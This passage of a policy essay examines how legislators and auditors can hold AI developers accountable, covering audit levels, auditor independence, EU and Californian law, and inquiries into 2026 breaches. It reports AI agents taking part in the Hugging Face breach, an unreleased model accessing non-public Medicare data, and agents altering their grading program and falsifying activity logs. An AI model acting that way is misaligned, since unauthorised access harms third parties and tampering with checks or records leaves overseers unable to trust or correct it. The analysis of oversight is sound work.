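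Rost's study cannot show how general the pattern is. He was the only rater, and he admits that another analyst might rate the borderline cases differently. The cases with the most capable AI include voluntary commitments by the developers, which are also the weakest institutions in his sample. Accountability might be poor because the systems are hard to understand, or because companies designed arrangements that require little of them. His six cases can't distinguish between these explanations. He rates the regulation of AI medical devices as strong on accountability, partly because the American regulator can recall a device, but this case doesn't help either because most of those devices do only one narrow task.

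Premise 4 is also weaker for AI than for reactors, because people give AI models so many tasks that smaller failures soon appear. OpenAI replayed 50,319 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra. Its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour in 42 of them, compared with 66 for the previous model. A legislator can compare those numbers as easily as counts of stuck valves.

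Neither model received a flag at the highest level of severity. By the 3/n rule, a clean record over 50,319 tasks rules out only rates above about 1 in 17,000. If people gave the model a million similar tasks a day, there could still be up to about 60 of the worst failures daily. Further use would narrow the estimate, but a developer may replace a model before it has built up a long record. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only two months after Astra.

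A developer can correct a mistake more easily than the owner of a reactor can. If the model runs on computers the developer controls, the developer can tighten the filters, suspend an account or withdraw the model within hours. But it cannot recall a stolen copy or undo an attack that has already succeeded.

### What experts disagree about

Experts on AI disagree about how large the risks are and how soon they will arrive, so a layperson who applies Anderson's test will find little consensus to rely on.

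In late 2025 Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from around the world about 24 risks. The experts answered in three rounds and saw one another's ratings and reasons before revising their own. They thought that 18 of the risks each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies took no further precautions. Their average estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5 per cent. With realistic precautions, they still put five risks above 10 per cent and none below 5 per cent.

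These numbers are less precise than they sound. A "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have pictured different kinds of harm, and that the averages reflect beliefs, not measured frequencies. They also cite an earlier forecasting tournament in which the estimated chance of AI causing human extinction this century was about 3 per cent. That is consistent with the higher figures, because extinction is a much worse outcome, but a company and its critics could each quote the number that suits them.

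Forecasts of timing are even harder to reconcile. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected AI to outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work by 2050, assuming it happens this century. A month earlier Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had estimated a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are about different events, but a legislator who believes Clark has far less time to pass a law.

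Neither developers nor campaigners can therefore settle the matter by saying that experts consider a model safe or expect a disaster. Anderson's advice to suspend judgement in the meantime is also hard to follow when a company goes from warning to release in 27 days. Goldman's point about copied opinions applies even where the 272 experts agreed, because they had read one another's answers, although some may have changed their minds for good reasons.

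They did agree that AI developers and governments had the most responsibility for dealing with the risks, and that users and the general public were the most exposed to them. So the people who set the thresholds are not the ones who would suffer most if the thresholds were too high. A legislator who wants to act on this could begin by asking OpenAI what marks each of the 14 experts in its biology survey proposed, and why it didn't use the most cautious ones.

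## Auditors, legislators and public inquiries as checks on AI developers

Even if OpenAI told a legislator what marks its 14 experts had proposed, she wouldn't know which was right. She could ask someone who does, much as a shareholder relies on accountants to check a company's books. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that if the law required Walmart to report its income but nobody audited the figure, the report would not reassure investors much. He sees the same gap in laws that require AI developers to publish safety plans, because nobody verifies that the developers follow the plans.

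An auditor could judge the developer's reasons on the public's behalf. Laypeople would then only have to decide whether to believe the auditor.

### What auditors would see

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers. In January 2026 he and a large group of researchers published *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a detailed design in which outside experts would verify developers' safety claims using information the public cannot see. Auditors would test models with and without their safeguards, read internal risk assessments and incident reports, and interview staff. To protect trade secrets, they might work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements.

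The auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can be misleading. A company's public chatbot may be well controlled while its staff use a version with fewer restrictions. The company may loosen a filter a week after the auditors leave. It may protect its public service well but store the model's files carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards. An audit of released products alone would have missed OpenAI's incidents in the summer of 2026, which involved models in training or testing.

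Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of one system, and largely the company's word about the rest | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
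| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Repeated tests, internal records and interviews | Undisclosed models and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access and continuous monitoring | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Unannounced inspections, hardware checks and several independent teams | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

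The paper recommends level 1 audits for every frontier developer and level 2 audits soon for the most advanced. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The paper counts a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, among the first level 1 audits. METR examined Anthropic's report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work.

The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full audit report. The public would get a summary of the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions, along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. A level 1 summary might report that auditors tested a system for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A legislator can understand that finding and its limits.

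The level matters because a clean result is stronger evidence of safety when the audit was more likely to find a fault. Suppose one company in five has a serious safety fault, and a level 1 audit would find it 40 per cent of the time and a level 2 audit 80 per cent of the time. If neither audit raises false alarms, a clean level 1 result lowers the probability of a fault from 20 to 13 per cent, and a clean level 2 result lowers it to about 5 per cent. These detection rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Until somebody does, a legislator can rank two audits but can't tell how much a clean result from either should reassure her.

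### Who chooses the auditor

The Institute for Law and AI, an American research group, objects to audits in which the developer picks the auditor. Its paper *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* is about independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to certify AI developers. Under the leading proposals, the developer would usually choose and pay its own verifier. A strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one, so competition might lower standards.

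Two past failures support the objection. Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron while approving its accounts, and both firms collapsed. The American aviation regulator let Boeing do much of the checking of its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. The Boeing case weakens an argument for licensed verifiers in a Fortune opinion piece (2026), which says that Boeing would not decide alone whether a faulty aircraft was ready to fly.

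Brundage and colleagues accept much of the objection. They would forbid payment that depends on the result, make auditors disclose financial ties, and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want auditors to avoid depending on one client, which other industries often limit to 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier AI developers, on equal contracts, would need seven clients to stay below 15 per cent, for example OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. It could also take other work, but there are so few frontier developers that it would still be reluctant to offend any of them.

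The Institute for Law and AI would instead make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to assess the risk accurately. That reason is weaker for catastrophes, because insurers cap what they pay. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage and its policy covers $1 billion. An audit that halved the chance would save the public $500 million on average but the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would not pay more than $5 million for it.

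Insurers also lack the information to set a price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. They would need auditors to find out, so insurance could not replace audits, though it could change who hires the auditor.

A proposal in Tech Policy Press would take the choice of assessors away from developers more directly, by having an independent fund select and pay them. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes verification organisations, concedes part of the point in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, where it argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better. According to Fortune (2026), Fathom and an AI insurance company both help to fund AVERI. The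 advocates of auditing therefore have their own interests, though this does not make their arguments wrong.

### Who judges the auditors

A legislator who can't evaluate a safety analysis can't evaluate an audit of it either, and any expert she appoints to check the auditor will also need checking. Brundage and his co-authors want an "auditor of auditors", but she would have the same difficulty evaluating that auditor's work.

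One possible precedent for supervising AI auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse to supervise the auditors of American companies. A similar body for AI would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw licences from bad auditors. Laypeople would have one institution to watch instead of dozens, but its inspectors would still need to understand AI models, and many of the people who understand them have worked for the developers.

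**Liability** would make auditors pay for careless work. But if an auditor dishonestly passed a system, this would be so hard to discover that only an enormous penalty would deter it, as with a company's false safety claims. Few auditors could pay such a penalty. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors who face enormous lawsuits may refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which most need examining. Better records would help courts tell carelessness from bad luck, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that documenting how developers manage risk could both improve safety and lower developers' costs.

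Rotation would replace each auditor after a few years, so that none would be trying to keep a client. But a new auditor needs time to learn how a company works, and few auditors are available. Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR, which evaluates AI models, had between 21 and 50 staff, and that only a few hundred people worldwide specialised in such evaluations.

Rival auditors could repeat each other's work. If an oversight body had a second team redo one audit in ten, chosen at random, a careless auditor who did 20 audits would have an 88 per cent chance of having at least one of them repeated (1 − 0.9²⁰), but one who did three would have only a 27 per cent chance. There are so few frontier developers that each auditor would do few audits, so the body would probably have to repeat most of them. A layperson could then see whether the teams agreed, though agreement would mean little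 if both had relied on the same misleading company documents.

Paying auditors with public money removes their commercial reason to please the developer, but it doesn't guarantee that anybody will act. The Swiss financial regulator had strong powers and had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

A legislator cannot judge whether an AI model is safe, so she has to rely on auditors and then decide whether to trust them. She has a better chance of judging whether an auditor saw everything it asked to see, who paid it, and whether a second team reached the same conclusion. These questions are easier because they are about conduct rather than technology, though answering them does not remove her need to trust experts. They protect her better against dishonest auditors than against mistaken ones, because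 in such a young field all the honest auditors may misunderstand a model in the same way.

### What powers existed by late 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers of the arrangements compared here. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. Those that sign a voluntary code, which helps them show compliance, also agree to independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues noted that Meta had not signed it.

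California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September. SB 813 lets the state recognise independent verification organisations. From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register. An auditor may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires developers to have an audit, although an audit may reduce their legal liability. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a software trade association opposed both laws because it feared conflicting standards, while OpenAI supported them.

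Nine days later, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies and creating a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Illinois, like California and New York, requires developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. State legislators can use these disclosures to compare a company's promises with its conduct, but the disclosure requirement alone does not let anyone stop a release.

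The federal government had so far relied on promises. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", with internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Earlier in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

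| Arrangement | Who can demand information | Who judges | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission and experts it appoints | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn, but developers don't need its approval first |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | An auditor, if a developer hires one | The auditor | The developer |
| White House accord | An outside auditor, on terms the company accepts | The auditor and a committee of the board | The developer |
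| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators | The evaluators | The developer |

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would go further by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers who report to federal officials. It would not resolve the Institute for Law and AI's objection, because developers would typically still choose their own verifiers.

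### The reports on the Hugging Face breach

Two inquiries in 2026 show what people outside a company could learn after something went wrong. The first concerned the July breach of Hugging Face, which the company disclosed on the 16th. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. Judged by Mark Bovens's three parts of accountability, the inquiry was strong on explanation but weak on consequences.

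OpenAI published its report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, published their own findings the same day. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. A United Nations scientific panel published a brief on 21 September. Citing that brief, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. This detail matters most to a lay reader because anyone can ask why that took two months.

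The UN panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. METR and Redwood could give the public a technical assessment that did not come from OpenAI. But their investigations depended on what OpenAI let them examine, and neither group could make the company answer.

OpenAI imposed most of the consequences of the breach on itself. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three similar incidents, then a fourth. In September Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the breach. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, was also investigating AI companies, but Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. Hawley had some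 power, but to use it well he needed the expertise of the outside groups, which had no power of their own.

### The Medicare hearing

The second inquiry had a lay forum from the start. On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and emailed a publicly listed government address on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports these dates and OpenAI's statement that the model accessed no personal health records.

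On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney after Altman declined to attend. The committee's 12 Labor, Liberal and independent members asked why OpenAI had not contacted ministers immediately. Kwon replied that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts, which he conceded was "not good enough", as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported. He also said that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone.

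Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed when somebody suggested the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. This was the most revealing admission, and obtaining it took no technical knowledge. Australia had been relying on what McCubbins and Schwartz call a fire alarm, and only OpenAI could have raised it.

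The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", so the committee did pass judgement. It judged the 84-day delay with confidence because doing so took no technical expertise. It was less able to judge Kwon's assurance that the company now monitored models in real time during training and had set an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet. OpenAI later told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. This quicker report supports him, but it doesn't show how many breaches OpenAI fails to notice.

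The hearing imposed no penalty, but it had consequences in Bovens's broader sense. OpenAI apologised in public and changed its rule on when to notify victims. The government set up a taskforce and was considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. It was also considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. Kwon's admission exposed a weakness in such a law, because a company that stays silent runs little risk of a fine if nobody else can discover the breach. Australia would also need its own way to find breaches, such as better monitoring of its websites or auditors who can read the developer's records.

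### Three questions anyone can ask

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to publish its answers to three questions:

1. Which person in the company has the power to stop a system, and who takes responsibility if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that choice, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the company do if AI systems start producing new ones too quickly for people to review?

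Companies could easily answer these questions with statements of good intent. The proposal therefore counts a reply as an answer only if it names a person, gives a date, includes a number that someone else can measure, and identifies a power to stop that the company has used or tested. A company that has never tested its power to stop may say so. A legislator can check for all four without evaluating technical reasons.

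Kwon's evidence in Sydney passes part of this test, because he gave dates and a number, the 48 hours. But he explained the delay by saying that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation", without saying who those people were. OpenAI's account of the Astra release similarly attributes the final decision to the company's leaders without naming them. The company has a better answer about stopping, because it has paused training and shelved a model. Those decisions show that someone inside OpenAI can say no, but they don't show whether anyone outside can.

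The promise to embed evaluators falls short on the second question. Amodei compared his plan to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for its pay, can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can freeze a product. The promised evaluators have an employee's access but none of these three safeguards. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying them from a shared fund and giving them, by contract, the power to stop certain training runs and releases. They think the arrangement will eventually need a law, because a developer could still leave the contract when a stop became expensive.

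For the third question, they want developers to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company releases a model every 60 days and one team needs 90 days to review each. After 360 days, the company has released six models and the team has reviewed four. A legislator can see the backlog growing without knowing what the reviewers found. They warn that the figures would not measure safety, because a long review can be poor and a company can start timing late. They suggest that developers also state in advance which checks they must finish before the next step.

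A developer could answer all three questions completely and still make a terrible decision. The named executive might be incompetent, and the tested stop might be set to trigger too late. Executives might also choose whatever is easiest to defend, as a surgeon can keep his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. The authors would judge executives by whether they answered warnings and disclosed uncertainty, rather than by how things turned out. But somebody would still have to understand a technical warning to tell whether an executive had answered it well. The authors disclose that three of the four work on tools for reviewing such decisions. They also grant that no theory they cite proves that their measures will work.

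Plain questions are therefore a good way to find out who made a decision, when, and what power they had to refuse. The Australian committee learned much of this in one hearing. Such questions don't reliably show whether the decision was right, though an executive who has to put her name to it has a stronger reason to find out.

### Whether AI could do the checking

People can no longer review everything a developer's models do. After the Australian breaches came to light, OpenAI was using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, which cost more than $500,000 a day. If all of it were plain text, someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 60 million years. Some of the checking therefore has to be automated. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could analyse or summarise material too sensitive for auditors to see directly.

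An AI checker brings back the regress in another form, because a layperson can't evaluate its reasoning either, but she can test its results. An auditor could hide 100 records of known misconduct in the data and count how many the checker finds. Anyone can understand a score of 95 out of 100, though real misconduct may be harder to spot than the planted examples. The checker may also share blind spots with the model it monitors, especially if the same company built both. During the July incident, agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs, so the checker needs records that the models under review cannot change.

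An AI system also can't be Bovens's actor, because it has no office or reputation to lose. If an AI checker clears a dangerous model, a legislator can summon the person who chose the checker, rather than the checker itself, and ask how many of the planted records it missed.
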